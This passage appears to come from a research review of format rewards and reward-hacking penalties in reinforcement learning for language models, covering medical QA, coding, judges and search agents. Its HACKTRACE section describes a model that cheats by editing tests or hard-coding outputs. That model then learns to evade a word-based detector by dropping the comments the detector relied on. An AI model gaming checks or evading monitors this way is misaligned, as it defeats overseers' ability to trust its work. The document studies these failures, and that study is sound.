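This is uncertain because the formula defines no reward for a right answer in the wrong format. A leaked right answer falls into that case, since Bin Tarek and Beheshti describe the wrong format by pointing to their two examples of hacking, one of which is a leaked answer. They describe the binary reward as 1 for any correct answer and reserve −1 for responses with both a wrong answer and the wrong format, which suggests that a leaked right answer gets 1. If the program gave 0 instead, the total would be between −0.25 and −0.5, below the total for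 a reasoned wrong answer.

| Response | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoned, correct format | 1 | 0 |
| Leaked and caught, $S$ = 0.6 | 0.7, if the binary reward is 1 | −1.3 |
| Leaked and missed by every check | 1 | 0 |

The table shows that caught leaks earn a low reward on average, even though those with right answers earn a high one. If the model is right 40% of the time with or without reasoning, reasoned answers average 0.4 and caught leaks average −0.5. The penalty that Bin Tarek and Beheshti designed for leaks would account for only 0.3 of that 0.9 difference, or a third. The other 0.6 would come from the −1 for wrong answers in the wrong format.

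Training uses REINFORCE, the basic policy gradient with a baseline. If the baseline is 0.4, a correct response that leaks its answer has an advantage of +0.3, so the next update would still make it more likely. A correct response that reasons first has an advantage of +0.6, and an incorrect one that leaks has −1.7. Over many responses, training should therefore discourage leaking, provided that the detector catches it.

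### The results

Bin Tarek and Beheshti trained two instruction-tuned models of about 3 billion parameters each, Llama3.2-3B and Qwen2.5-3B, for one pass over 1,000 four-option MedQA questions. They tested each model on 200 other MedQA questions and 200 health questions from MMLU-Pro. The hacking rate is the share of responses that either penalty's detector flags. The ± figures come from their paper.

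| Model | MedQA accuracy | MedQA hacking rate | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, untrained | 0.41 ± 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.18 ± 0.04 | 0.30 |
| Llama, fine-tuned | 0.41 ± 0.05 | 0.11 | 0.20 ± 0.05 | 0.32 |
| Llama, composite reward | 0.42 ± 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.15 ± 0.02 | 0.36 |
| Qwen, untrained | 0.10 ± 0.00 | 0.60 ± 0.48 | 0.12 ± 0.00 | 0.57 ± 0.49 |
| Qwen, fine-tuned | 0.34 ± 0.47 | 0.23 ± 0.42 | 0.19 ± 0.32 | 0.45 ± 0.55 |
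| Qwen, composite reward | 0.40 ± 0.30 | 0.05 ± 0.20 | 0.19 ± 0.35 | 0.20 ± 0.31 |

It is unclear how the fine-tuned models in the middle rows were trained. Bin Tarek and Beheshti say these models "incorporate RLVR" without the new reward, but the procedure they describe is supervised fine-tuning on formatted examples. If these models had no reinforcement learning, the last row for each model reflects the effects of both reinforcement learning and the penalties.

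The Qwen results are the strongest evidence for the penalties. On MedQA, Qwen's hacking rate fell from 0.23 to 0.05. Allowing for sampling error with 200 questions per test, the true drop is between about 11 and 25 points. The drop on MMLU-Pro, from 0.45 to 0.20, is also too large to be explained by the choice of questions. This calculation doesn't account for variation between training runs.

The printed ± figures are less useful. Several of the Qwen ranges match the standard deviation of individual pass/fail results, which is 0.47 for a rate of 0.34 and does not measure the uncertainty of the average. Others have no obvious explanation, such as the ±0.55 on Qwen's hacking rate of 0.45, which is larger than the standard deviation of 200 pass/fail results can be.

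The effect on accuracy is less clear. Qwen's gain on MedQA, from 0.34 to 0.40, is within sampling error, as the data are consistent with anything from a 3-point loss to a 15-point gain. The gain may also come entirely from better formatting. Untrained Qwen scored 0.10 on four-option questions, where blind guessing would score 0.25, so the program probably failed to find an answer in many of its responses. If flagged responses never counted as right, the fine-tuned Qwen was right on 44% of its unflagged responses (0.34/0.77) and the composite-reward Qwen on 42% (0.40/0.95). On that assumption, the composite reward improved how the model presented its answers but not its ability to answer medical questions.

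The Llama results give little support to the claim that the penalties reduce hacking. On MedQA, the composite-reward model had a hacking rate of 0.06, compared with 0.11 for the fine-tuned version, a borderline difference that could be due to chance. The untrained model had the lowest rate, at 0.03, although Bin Tarek and Beheshti describe the composite-reward model's rate as the second highest, after the untrained model's.

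On MMLU-Pro, Llama's hacking rose from 0.32 to 0.36 and its accuracy fell from 0.20 to 0.15. Either change could be due to chance, but there is no sign that what Llama learned from the penalties carried over to unfamiliar questions.

Bin Tarek and Beheshti attribute the poor result to the wider knowledge that MMLU-Pro demands. That could explain why every version of Llama scored low, but not why the composite-reward version scored lowest. The test itself may also have been flawed. MMLU-Pro questions have up to ten options, but the published prompt asks for A, B, C or D. If Bin Tarek and Beheshti did not adapt the prompt, it ruled out the right answer to many questions.

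### Measuring hacking with the penalty's own detector

The same detectors set the penalties during training and measure the hacking rates in the results. The rate would fall whether the model stopped leaking answers or began leaking them in ways the detectors miss, so the drop shows only that the model learned to avoid being flagged.

This matters much more for premature answer revelation, where wording can hide the fault, than for text placed before the think block. That text can be measured by a word count, which is hard to game and captures most of what the designers care about.

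A second set of results reports the two faults separately at different thresholds. Without the composite reward, 13% of responses had too much text before the think block, and at most 1% leaked the answer. With it, the figures were 2% and 0%, so almost all of the improvement was in structure. Bin Tarek and Beheshti do not name the model used, and the overall rates of 13% and 2% match neither model in the main results.

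The experiment could hardly test the leak penalty because the measured leak rate was 1% or less from the start. Leaks may have been rare because both models had already been trained to follow instructions, and the Microsoft researchers expected fine-tuned models to leak less than a base model, or the detector may have missed them. An independent count of leaked answers would show which explanation is right.

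The reported experiments used similarity thresholds from 0.5 to 1.5 and word limits from 5 to 50. Cosine similarity cannot exceed 1, so the leak penalty could never apply at thresholds above 1. The published figures cover only thresholds of 0.5 and 0.6 and limits of 40 to 50 words, too few settings to show how a strict limit would change the rates.

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *HACKTRACE*, show in a programming task how inaccurate a detector can become once training penalises what it flags. They trained the model Qwen3-8B to write code that passes a visible set of tests. It could cheat, for example by editing the tests or hard-coding the expected outputs. They subtracted a penalty from the reward using a classifier based on which words appear in the code, and used a separate model, GPT-5.4, to judge which passing solutions actually cheated.

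By step 240, cheating had returned to 46% of the passing solutions in training. The word-based classifier scored 339 of 344 shortcuts as more likely clean than not. The model had largely stopped writing the comments that the classifier relied on. A detector that reads the model's internal activations, which was not used in that run, flagged 96% of the same shortcuts. If Jiang and colleagues had measured cheating with the word-based classifier, they would have reported that the penalty had almost eliminated it.

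One text-based penalty did still work at step 240. It combined features of the code's structure with features of its input and output values, and it kept cheating at 1.2%. Bin Tarek and Beheshti's run was also much shorter, at one pass over 1,000 questions, so their models had less opportunity to learn evasive wording. Their results do not show whether the low rates would have lasted in a longer run.

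Jiang and colleagues also tested different penalty sizes. They subtract $\lambda$ times the detector's score, between 0 and 1, from a reward of 1 for passing. When $\lambda$ is below 1, a detected cheat always gets a higher reward than an honest failure, as the leaked right answer does under a weight of 0.5. In one setting, 82% of passing solutions were cheats when there was no penalty. With the activation-based penalty, the share was 81% at a $\lambda$ of 0.5, 30% at 1 and 3% at 10.

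A model has less incentive to leak a medical answer than to edit a test, because leaking doesn't make a wrong answer count as right. A weight of 0.5 might therefore be enough for medical questions. Jiang and colleagues also told their model to pass the tests by any means necessary, which probably increased cheating.

With the strong penalties in *HACKTRACE* ($\lambda$ values of 2 and 10), 27–32% of attempts passed honestly, compared with 5–8% without a penalty. The model evidently learned to solve more of the problems once cheating was no longer rewarded. A similar gain seems less likely on recall questions.

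*When Confidence Rises Too Early* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) looks for early answers without using the wording of the response. It measures how settled a model is on an answer after each reasoning step, using the entropy (the spread) of its predictions at the point where it would state an answer. The paper tests this on responses that succeeded only because of a planted hint or a faulty checker. In mathematics, with Qwen2.5-3B, the method scored 0.73 to 0.91 on F1, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms, while a GPT-4o monitor reading the text scored 0.60 to 0.64.

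Their method would work differently on medical exams. A model that has already stored the right drug could be confident from the first word without exploiting anything. High early confidence would then flag both questions that need no reasoning and questions where the model skipped it.

### Human and model judges

Bin Tarek and Beheshti also asked fifteen people with college degrees but no clinical expertise to compare responses. Each person saw ten pairs, with one response from Llama trained with the composite reward and one from Llama without that training. They chose the response that better followed the format, or said that both or neither did.

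The trained model won 74 of the 150 judgements and the untrained model 25, with 35 votes for both and 16 for neither. The trained model therefore won about three times as many votes as the untrained one, not "more than five times" as stated in the paper. The reported chi-square statistic, which measures how far the votes depart from an even four-way split, is 13.36, but the published counts give about 52. The correct value is stronger evidence against an even split, although the test assumes 150 independent votes and these votes covered only ten pairs of responses. The trained model won an outright majority on five of the ten pairs.

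The comparison with an untrained model also does not isolate the effect of the penalties, because ordinary fine-tuning teaches the format too. The votes conflict with the detectors, which flagged untrained Llama less often than the composite-reward version on MedQA (3% against 6%). The human raters may have noticed format faults that the detectors do not cover, or the ten pairs may have been unrepresentative. Either way, the study does not confirm the hacking rates.

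For a further check, GPT-4o and MedGemma-4B, a smaller medical model, judged responses to 50 questions. Bin Tarek and Beheshti report how well the two judges' scores correlated, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is none:

| Criterion | Fine-tuned Llama | Composite-reward Llama |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.62 | 0.31 |
| Format | −0.19 | 0.02 |
| Reasoning quality | −0.11 | 0.055 |
| Reward hacking | −0.12 | 0.00 |
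| Answer leakage | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The caption describes this as better agreement with the composite reward, but agreement on accuracy halved, and agreement on everything else is close to zero for both models. Correlations also don't show which model's responses were better. A judge that gave every response the same leakage score would have no meaningful correlation with the other, so the near-zero correlations could mean that leaks were rare, that the judges couldn't detect them, or both.

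One published example suggests that the smaller judge was unreliable. The response gives its answer first, then about 70 words of explanation, and only then starts a think block. It diagnoses salicylate poisoning, although the patient's salicylate level in the question is normal. MedGemma rated the response compliant overall, even though the response breaks the required order and would exceed the word limit.

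### Later medical rewards

Researchers have since built on the idea of a hacking penalty for medical models more than they have repeated the experiment. Hua, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Evidence-Seeking Diagnostic Reasoning with Large Language Models*, cite Bin Tarek and Beheshti and add a penalty to a different task. Their 7-billion-parameter model reads a pathology case, lists possible diagnoses, requests further tests and then gives a final diagnosis. Its reward is:

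$$R=\begin{cases}R_{\text{diagnosis}}+R_{\text{tests}}-0.3\,h & \text{no format violations}\\ -0.5\,n & n\text{ format violations}\end{cases}$$

Here $h$ is 1 if a judge model detects hacking and 0 otherwise. The diagnosis reward is higher when the correct disease comes early in a short list, and a useful set of tests adds 0.1. Any format violation overrides the rest of the reward, so a correct diagnosis in a broken format has a definite score. Bin Tarek and Beheshti's formula does not define a score for that case.

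The hacks are different too, since the model could add rare diseases to every list in case one was right, or name a category so broad that the judge would accept it. To catch vague answers, Hua and colleagues give the judge a set of related but incorrect diagnoses for the case. If the model's diagnosis matches most of them, the judge treats it as too vague. Because this check tests the answer's content, changing the wording would not be enough to avoid it.

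Qwen2.5-32B judged the diagnoses during training, so the final tests used DeepSeek-R1, Qwen2.5-Max and GPT-5 as judges instead. A human expert who checked 50 cases agreed substantially with these judges. The trained model's initial list contained the correct diagnosis in 64.8% of cases, slightly more than the 63.6% for QwQ-32B, a much larger reasoning model. But its final diagnosis was correct in only 38.2% of cases, compared with 48.2% for QwQ-32B.

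The three judges' scores differed most on the 110 English cases, where Qwen2.5-Max gave the trained model 68.8%, DeepSeek-R1 60.9% and GPT-5 56.4%. Qwen2.5-Max, which gave the highest score, is from the same model family as the judge used in training. With so few cases, the pattern could be due to chance, but it is also consistent with the trained model having learned some of that family's preferences.

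The ablations in the body of the paper vary the diagnosis reward and the simulator that supplies test results. They do not remove the hacking penalty, so its effect on hacking and accuracy remains unknown.

*FaithMed* (2026) rewards good reasoning steps instead of searching for faults. Training with this reward raised overall accuracy over the untrained models by 9.2 points for a 1.7-billion-parameter model and 8.7 points for a 4-billion-parameter one. Rewarding only the final answer also helped, but less. Scoring the reasoning as a whole was less reliable, and after supervised fine-tuning it helped little or lowered accuracy. A single penalty for a whole think block, such as the leak penalty, is similarly coarse because it doesn't identify which sentence caused the deduction.

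### Penalising short reasoning instead

Zhang and colleagues also proposed penalising very short reasoning as a remedy for *Med-RLVR*. Some medical models trained with length-related rewards have exploited them by repeating text. *Gazal-R1* (2025) describes a model that began repeating phrases to earn a length reward, so its developers added a repetition penalty based on three-word sequences. *AdaThink-Med* (2025) reports that Llama models padded their reasoning with repetition on hard questions that they answered wrongly, while Qwen models did not. The two families also differed in Bin Tarek and Beheshti's experiment, so a penalty that works on one may not work on the other.

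Dong, Gupta and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test in *LLM Reasoning for Subjective Tasks*, though not on medical questions. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to make yes/no judgements for Netflix, such as whether a query is sensitive. With only a correctness reward, the reasoning got shorter after about 70 steps as the model began guessing. They then tried three rewards for length. The first rewards every extra token. The second deducts points in proportion to how far the response falls short of a target length, so it acts as a reasoning penalty. The third rewards length only when the answer is right and the response is shorter than the target.

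The table gives macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for "yes" and "no", followed by the approximate response length in tokens.

| Training | Query sensitivity | Response quality |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.805 / 300 | 0.539 / 280 |
| Correctness only | 0.749 / 170 | 0.519 / 150 |
| Pay for every token | 0.210 / 8,192 | 0.185 / 8,192 |
| Penalty below the target length | 0.760 / 990 | 0.525 / 950 |
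| Pay for length only if right | 0.851 / 980 | 0.572 / 960 |

The penalty restored the length of the responses but hardly any of the accuracy. The model wrote coherent filler and then guessed, and it still did worse on both tasks than before training. Rewarding length only when the answer was correct produced responses of almost the same length with much better scores, so length alone cannot explain the gain.

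The model could still have earned the third reward, the length bonus, by padding a lucky guess, but the higher scores suggest that it did more than pad. This may be because reasoning that raised its accuracy also let it earn the bonus more often. The scores are averages over five runs, reported without a measure of spread.

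## Experiments that add or remove the format term

Training the same model with and without a format term is the most direct way to measure the term's effect on accuracy. Researchers have done this in mathematics, visual reasoning, search and the training of model judges, and their results disagree. A penalty for bad format ruined one training run, but in other experiments accuracy fell when researchers removed the format term.

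### A penalty that ended in collapse

Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained ten base models in *SimpleRL-Zoo* using zero RL, reinforcement learning with no earlier fine-tuning on example responses. Their standard reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 for anything else. To test a format rule, they also trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B with a reward of −1 for any response that broke the required format, for example by leaving the final answer outside a LaTeX box.

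With the penalty, Llama's responses grew rapidly early in training without any gain in accuracy, and the run collapsed. Qwen followed the format from the start, but later its accuracy fell and its reasoning became much shorter. With the standard reward, average accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks rose from 10.6% to 22.0% for Llama and from 40.3% to 55.2% for Qwen. The results with the penalty appear only as curves, so there are no final scores to compare with these.

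Zeng and colleagues explain that many base models cannot follow the format at first, so the penalty falls on correct solutions. Suppose Llama answers a question eight times. Two responses have wrong answers in a box. The other six have no box, and two of them are right. If the program can read answers outside a box, the standard reward gives the two right answers an advantage of +1.73 and the rest −0.58. With the penalty, the two boxed wrong answers get +1.73, and the six unboxed responses, including the two right ones, get −0.58.

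The format rule also makes the reward of 1 much rarer. Before training, Llama solves about 40% of GSM8K problems. If it boxed one answer in ten, only about 4% of its responses would earn 1. If all the questions were equally hard, about 72% of groups of eight would then have no response that earned 1, compared with under 2% without the rule. Zeng and colleagues saw the same symptoms, longer responses with no gain in accuracy, when they trained Mistral-7B on questions that were too hard for it. A format that the model rarely produces may do similar damage, because in both cases few responses earn a positive reward.

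Some of the damage to Llama may have come from the prompt. In the standard runs, Llama received a short prompt that asks only for step-by-step reasoning. The run with the penalty probably used a longer prompt that also asks for a boxed answer, since penalizing a missing box makes little sense otherwise. The longer prompt had made weaker models write irrelevant or nonsensical text early in training.

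Qwen's decline is harder to explain, because a format term stops affecting GRPO once every response passes the check. A few responses, the longest ones, may have kept failing. Training cut responses off at 8,192 tokens, and a response that ends before its box earns −1, while a short wrong answer in a box earns 0. That difference would favour shorter reasoning, as in the earlier comparison between a one-line answer and a long derivation, and is consistent with the responses getting shorter. This explanation is a guess, and a single run can also decline by chance.

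### Leaving the term out

*Open-Reasoner-Zero* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) trained Qwen2.5 base models with PPO and a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. It based its prompt on the one in *DeepSeek-R1* but did not use that paper's format reward. The models still learned the format the prompt asked for early in training. Hu and colleagues conclude that such a simple reward is sufficient and even optimal, because it leaves no room for reward hacking.

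The second part of that conclusion is too strong, since a correctness reward also rewards lucky guesses. The training data excluded multiple-choice questions because a rule-based checker has trouble evaluating them, and this also removed the questions on which guessing works best.

Their reward still depends on format because their strict extractor reads only the answer tags. This is equivalent to multiplying correctness by format, at least for the answer tags. They left out the separate reward for a wrong answer in the right format.

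The layout was easy to learn in this case. The prompt describes it, repeats the instruction about the answer tags, and ends with an opening think tag, which Xie and colleagues recommend. Even before training, the base model was likely to produce well-formatted responses.

*SimpleRL-Zoo*'s version without a format term is more permissive. Llama's usual prompt does not ask for a box, so the program must be able to credit an unboxed answer. Both papers conclude that a separate format term is unnecessary, but only *SimpleRL-Zoo* tests what happens when a model can earn the full reward without following the layout.

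Hu and colleagues did not train a comparison model with a format reward. Their 32-billion-parameter model did better on three benchmarks than a DeepSeek model trained from the same base, and needed a tenth of the training steps. The two teams' methods also differed in other ways, including their algorithms, so this comparison cannot show whether DeepSeek's format reward lowered accuracy.

### Where removing the term lowered accuracy

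Wu and colleagues rewarded good format as much as a correct answer in their multilingual training. When they removed the format reward, average accuracy on MGSM, a set of 250 grade-school math problems in 11 languages, fell from 75.9% to 71.7% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.7% to 61.6% for a 3-billion-parameter one. For the larger model, this 4.2-point loss exceeds the 2.9 points that the paper's main idea, training on reasoning in many languages, gained over ordinary GRPO.

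Wu and colleagues attribute the loss to poor responses during training. Without the format reward, the model often skipped its reasoning, added irrelevant text or repeated itself, especially in languages such as Thai and Swahili. The problem was worst in a model with 1.5 billion parameters.

The scores for individual languages only partly fit this account. In the 7-billion-parameter model, accuracy fell by 5.6 points on English questions but only 0.4 on Thai. In the 3-billion-parameter model, it fell by 10 points on Thai and rose by 4 on Swahili. With 250 questions per language, a change of a few points in one language means little, but the average fell at both sizes. The experiment also removed the 100-character minimum for reasoning, so removing the layout check may not have caused the drop.

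The researchers also replaced the thinking label and hash signs with think tags and a boxed answer for the base version of the 7-billion-parameter model. This raised average accuracy from 74.8% to 76.1% but lowered accuracy on English questions from 92.0% to 88.8%. Base models also continued after the answer by inventing a new task, and the researchers deducted 0.5 from the format reward when this happened.

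In *ATLAS*, Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026) found a smaller effect in a 7-billion-parameter model that reasons about images. They gave the model five special tokens that stand for visual operations, such as drawing a line or marking a region. The reward adds points for a correct answer, good format and use of these tokens, and subtracts points for long responses and too many special tokens. Trained with the full reward, the model averaged 51.3% on BLINK, a test of visual reasoning. Its average was 50.0% without the format reward, 49.2% without the length penalty and 47.0% without the penalty for too many special tokens.

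Guo and colleagues report that without the format reward, the model was less reliable at writing final answers that a program could parse. The 1.3-point loss may therefore reflect unparseable answers instead of worse visual reasoning. The loss is also small compared with other variation in their results. When they switched from GRPO to their own version of it, the BLINK average rose by only 0.8 points, but one category rose by 9.8 and another fell by 7.7.

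The largest drop came from removing the penalty for too many special tokens, after which the model wrote up to 18.7 of them per response. Guo and colleagues say the model was hacking the reward for using these tokens. But they define that reward to be the same for one token as for twenty, and only correct answers receive it. A possible cause is the extra loss term in their algorithm, which strengthens the update on special tokens and so makes them more likely after a successful response.

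In *Toward robust LLM-based judges*, Zhou, Huang and colleagues (2026) tested a format penalty on a model that compares two responses and picks the better one. The reward is 1 for a correct choice, and bad formatting subtracts 0.5. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model with and without the penalty, starting from the same fine-tuned checkpoint.

| Measure | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
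|---|---|---|
| Correct choices reversed by an irrelevant cue (lower is better) | 13.6% | 10.8% |
| RewardBench | 77.9% | 79.7% |
| JudgeBench | 42.9% | 49.7% |
| RMB | 63.4% | 60.7% |
| RM-Bench | 60.9% | 59.3% |

The cues in the first row include a confident tone, a false citation and a claim that most people prefer the worse response. The other rows show agreement with reference judgements. A choice counts as correct only if the judge picks the right response in both orders, so a judge guessing at random each time would score 25%.

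Zhou and colleagues say that without the format penalty, the judge tends to give a verdict without reasoning first. The penalty would then be working as a reasoning penalty. Consistent with this explanation, when they kept the penalty but began with examples that contained verdicts without reasoning, the resulting judge reversed 14.3% of its correct choices.

The drop from 13.6% to 10.8% is based on more than 3,000 choices per version, so it is too large to be explained by the selection of test questions. The gain on JudgeBench is less certain. Three judges that differed only in which model wrote the reasoning in their starting examples had JudgeBench scores ranging from 40.6% to 49.7%. All three trained with the format penalty, yet two scored below the judge that trained without it. The losses on RMB and RM-Bench are smaller and could also be due to chance.

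### Search agents

A search agent writes queries, reads the results and then answers. Each of these steps has its own required layout, so an agent has more chances to break the format than a model that writes a single solution.

*Search-P1* (2026) compares three ways of handling formatting errors: no format reward, a strict rule that sets the whole reward to zero, and a softer rule that does not. Under the strict rule, the agent received almost no reward early in training because it made many formatting errors. The agent learned fastest under the softer rule. This comparison is about learning speed, and a faster start does not guarantee higher final accuracy.

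*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* (2026) tests three rewards with three random seeds each. The first gives credit only when the model's answer exactly matches the reference answer. The second gives partial credit, using an F1 score for the words the two answers share. The third adds a format floor to the F1 reward.

The exact-match reward came last with all three seeds, which would happen by chance one time in 27. F1 with the format floor came first with two seeds, and F1 alone came first with the other. Since exact match was always last, one of the two F1 rewards had to come first at least twice, so the two-to-one split is no evidence that the format term improves accuracy.

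The reward with the format floor gave the most consistent scores across seeds, but the best single score, 0.352, came from a run without it. The paper therefore recommends the format floor for consistent results and F1 alone for the highest possible score. Both recommendations rest on only three seeds, which is weak evidence. In an earlier pilot with a 0.6-billion-parameter model, the reward with the format floor scored lowest.

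### Adding terms for length, steps and language

*Shaping Reasoning Through Rewards* (Pradipta, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at the University of Groningen, kept the format term and added others. Pradipta trained the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 1,000 GSM8K questions with three rewards and ran each version five times. In every version, a badly formatted response received no reward.

| Weight or result | Minimal reward | With length and repetition | With step markers too |
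|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Format | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Length | none | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Lack of repetition | none | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Step markers | none | none | 0.1 |
| GSM8K accuracy | 48.4% | 22.8% | 29.9% |

Pradipta concludes that simpler rewards work better. The comparison does not isolate the effect of the added terms, because he also cut the format weight from 0.2 to 0.05. The lower weight is unlikely to be the main cause of the difference, since nearly all responses followed the format in every version. The thesis also cannot show what the format term contributes, because every version included it.

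The length term is a more likely cause. It gives a very short wrong answer −0.9 and a wrong answer of 500 tokens or more −0.1. After weighting, padding a wrong answer adds only 0.08 to the reward, a tenth of what a correct answer earns. But when all six responses in a group are wrong and well formatted, their rewards differ only in length and repetition, and GRPO scales up those differences until they affect training as strongly as a difference in correctness would. The model learned to write long responses with little content, and three of the five runs with the second reward collapsed.

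The learning rate may have contributed to the collapses. It was 50 times the rate that Wu et al., Hu et al. and Zhou et al. used, and large updates can make training unstable under any reward.

The effect of rewarding step markers is unclear. Nearly all responses contained markers such as "Step 1" when they were rewarded, but 64.9% also contained them under the minimal reward, which did not reward them. Accuracy was higher with the step-marker term than with the length and repetition terms alone, though it varied widely between runs.

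The thesis also reports that responses with step markers were correct 48–52% of the time under all three rewards. If nearly all responses under the third reward had markers, its overall accuracy should have been close to 50%, not 29.9%, so the two figures cannot both describe the same set of responses.

Adding the language reward in *DeepSeek-R1* also lowered performance slightly on coding, with no clear effect on mathematics.

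Performance may drop because this reward is a proportion, whereas a tag check is pass or fail. If every answer in a group is correct but the reasoning ranges from 98% to 100% English, the rewards differ mainly in the language term, and GRPO scales that difference up. The language reward can therefore keep affecting the updates after the model has almost stopped mixing languages. Mistral's language bonus is pass or fail, so it stops affecting the updates once every response earns it. This may be why Mistral saw little change in reasoning performance.

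### The results side by side

The third column of the table shows the effect of including the format term. A dash means the study gives no figure or count with the result.

| Study | Model | Term or rule | Effect on accuracy | Effect on format | Runs per version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | −1 for bad format | Training collapsed | – | – |
| Zeng and colleagues | Qwen-2.5-7B | −1 for bad format | Fell late in training | Followed the format from the start | – |
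| Hu and colleagues | Qwen2.5 base models | No format term, strict extractor | No comparison run | Learned the format early | – |
| *DeepSeek-R1* | A DeepSeek-R1 model | Share of words in the target language | Slightly lower on coding, no clear change in mathematics | More readable | – |
| Pradipta | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Length, repetition and step terms added to accuracy and format | Fell from 48.4% to 22.8% and 29.9% | Near 100% in every version | 5 |
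| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | +1 for good format and 100 characters of reasoning | +4.2 points | Less skipped reasoning and irrelevant text | – |
| Wu and colleagues | Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | The same | +3.1 points | The same | – |
| Guo and colleagues | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Reward for good format | +1.3 points | More answers that a program could read | – |
| Zhou and colleagues | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | −0.5 for bad format | +6.8 points on JudgeBench, −2.7 on RMB | Less skipped reasoning | – |
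| *Search-P1* | Search agent | Soft or strict format rule | Fastest learning with the soft rule | Frequent early errors under the strict rule | – |
| *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents* | Small search agent | Format floor added to F1 | Higher with two seeds, lower with one | – | 3 |

### What may explain the disagreement

The three experiments in which removing the term lowered accuracy all started with models already trained to follow instructions or fine-tuned on examples. Llama-3.1-8B, which collapsed, started as a base model that struggled with the format. A strict rule has little to reinforce when a model rarely produces the format. If 5% of responses pass the check, about two thirds of groups of eight contain no passing response.

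A model that starts out weak at following instructions does not always collapse. Zeng and colleagues counted Qwen2.5-1.5B among the weaker instruction followers and gave it the short prompt too. In Pradipta's experiment, the same model reached nearly 100% correct format, even though badly formatted responses earned no reward. It presumably produced the tags often enough at first for training to reinforce them.

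The size of the penalty determines whether a correct answer in a bad format scores above or below a wrong answer in a good one. The table compares these two scores. Its last two rows assume that the program can still read the badly formatted answer.

| Reward | Correct, bad format | Wrong, good format |
|---|---|---|
| Zeng and colleagues, with the penalty | −1 | 0 |
| Pradipta, minimal reward | 0 | 0.2 |
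| Hu and colleagues | 0 | 0 |
| Wu and colleagues | 1 | 1 |
| Zhou and colleagues | 0.5 | 0 |

The collapse occurred under the rule that penalizes a badly formatted correct answer most heavily. Only Zhou and colleagues' rule scores such an answer above a well-formatted wrong one. Pradipta's minimal reward also scores the well-formatted wrong answer higher, but it did no obvious harm. The order of the two scores matters mainly while the model still produces many correct answers in a bad format, and that stage can be short.

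Two experiments without a format term can still give the model very different incentives to follow the layout, depending on the answer extractor used during training. *Open-Reasoner-Zero* uses a strict extractor, so the model must still learn the layout to earn any reward. If the extractor also accepts answers outside the layout, removing the format term leaves the model no reason to follow the layout.

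If a test uses a strict extractor, better formatting alone can raise the score. This may have happened in *ATLAS*, but not in the GDPO tool-calling test, where badly formatted calls still earned credit. Scoring the same responses with both a strict and a lenient extractor would show how much of a gain comes from formatting.

The earlier analysis of skipped reasoning also suggests that a penalty matters most on tasks where guesses are often right, such as choosing between two responses, where a judge that guesses is right half the time. The results of Wu and colleagues fit this less well, because their models also skipped steps on school mathematics, where guesses are rarely right. Those models may have been able to solve some of the easier problems without writing out the steps.

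### Teaching the format beforehand

Developers can also teach the format by supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning, so that fewer correct answers are penalized later. Zhou and colleagues did this with about 1,200 examples that included reasoning. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, the extra stage cut the share of correct choices reversed by irrelevant cues from 12.7% to 10.8% and raised the RewardBench score from 76.2% to 79.7%. It hardly changed the JudgeBench score.

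Longer fine-tuning on less relevant examples had the opposite effect in *SimpleRL-Zoo*. Zeng and colleagues fine-tuned the 24-billion-parameter Mistral-Small on a general instruction dataset for different numbers of steps, then applied the same reinforcement learning to each version. The table gives each version's best average accuracy on mathematics within the first 100 reinforcement learning iterations.

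| Fine-tuning steps | Accuracy after reinforcement learning |
|---|---|
| 0 | 49.6% |
| 10 | 48.2% |
| 20 | 44.6% |
| 200 | 38.9% |
| 1,000 | 34.4% |
| 4,000 | 34.0% |

Fine-tuning on short mathematics solutions also limited later gains and reduced how often the model checked its work or considered alternatives. These examples taught a style of answering as well as a layout, so the smaller gains can't be attributed to learning the format alone. A small set of examples with the kind of reasoning the task needs, as in Zhou and colleagues' experiment, seems less likely to narrow what the model tries during reinforcement learning.

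## Runs that reward format and ignore correctness

When every answer in a group is wrong, only the format term separates the responses, so a composite reward trains the model as a format-only reward would. A format-only run applies that reward to every question, which isolates the effect of the format term. It also shows how much of a measured gain comes from writing answers in a form that the checking program can find. If format-only training raises a score as much as a correctness reward does, the gain is not evidence that checking the answers helped.

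Some studies add a run that rewards responses at random. This reward carries no information, so any change comes from the training procedure or from chance.

### Better samples without a better best guess

In *Is It RL or Data?*, Chaudhry (2026) ran both controls on a counting task. For each question, the model must filter and transform a range of integers in several steps, then give one number, such as the median of what remains. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on 100 questions. The correctness reward is 1 for the right integer and has no format term. The format-only reward is 1 for any response that states an explicit final answer and finishes within the token limit.

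| Reward | Test accuracy, greedy | Test accuracy, sampled | GSM8K accuracy, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 67.3% | 42.5% | 88.0% |
| Correctness | 78.7% | 77.1% | 92.7% |
| Format only | 63.7% | 60.3% | 93.2% |
| Random | 47.7% | 33.6% | 85.0% |

The controls ran once each. The greedy test score for correctness comes from the run with the same random seed as the controls. The other two correctness scores are averages over three runs.

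Format-only training raised sampled accuracy on the test by almost 18 points but lowered greedy accuracy. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token at every step, so it tests one response per question, roughly the model's best guess. Sampling draws each token according to its probability, so it tests the full range of what the model writes. Before training, only 77% of sampled responses stated an explicit answer, and sampled accuracy was 25 points below greedy accuracy. After training, 99% stated one, and the gap was 3 points.

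More of the samples probably reached a conclusion. The extractor was not simply finding more answers. If a response has no answer line or box, Chaudhry's program takes the last integer anywhere in the text, so it could already extract an answer from almost every finished response.

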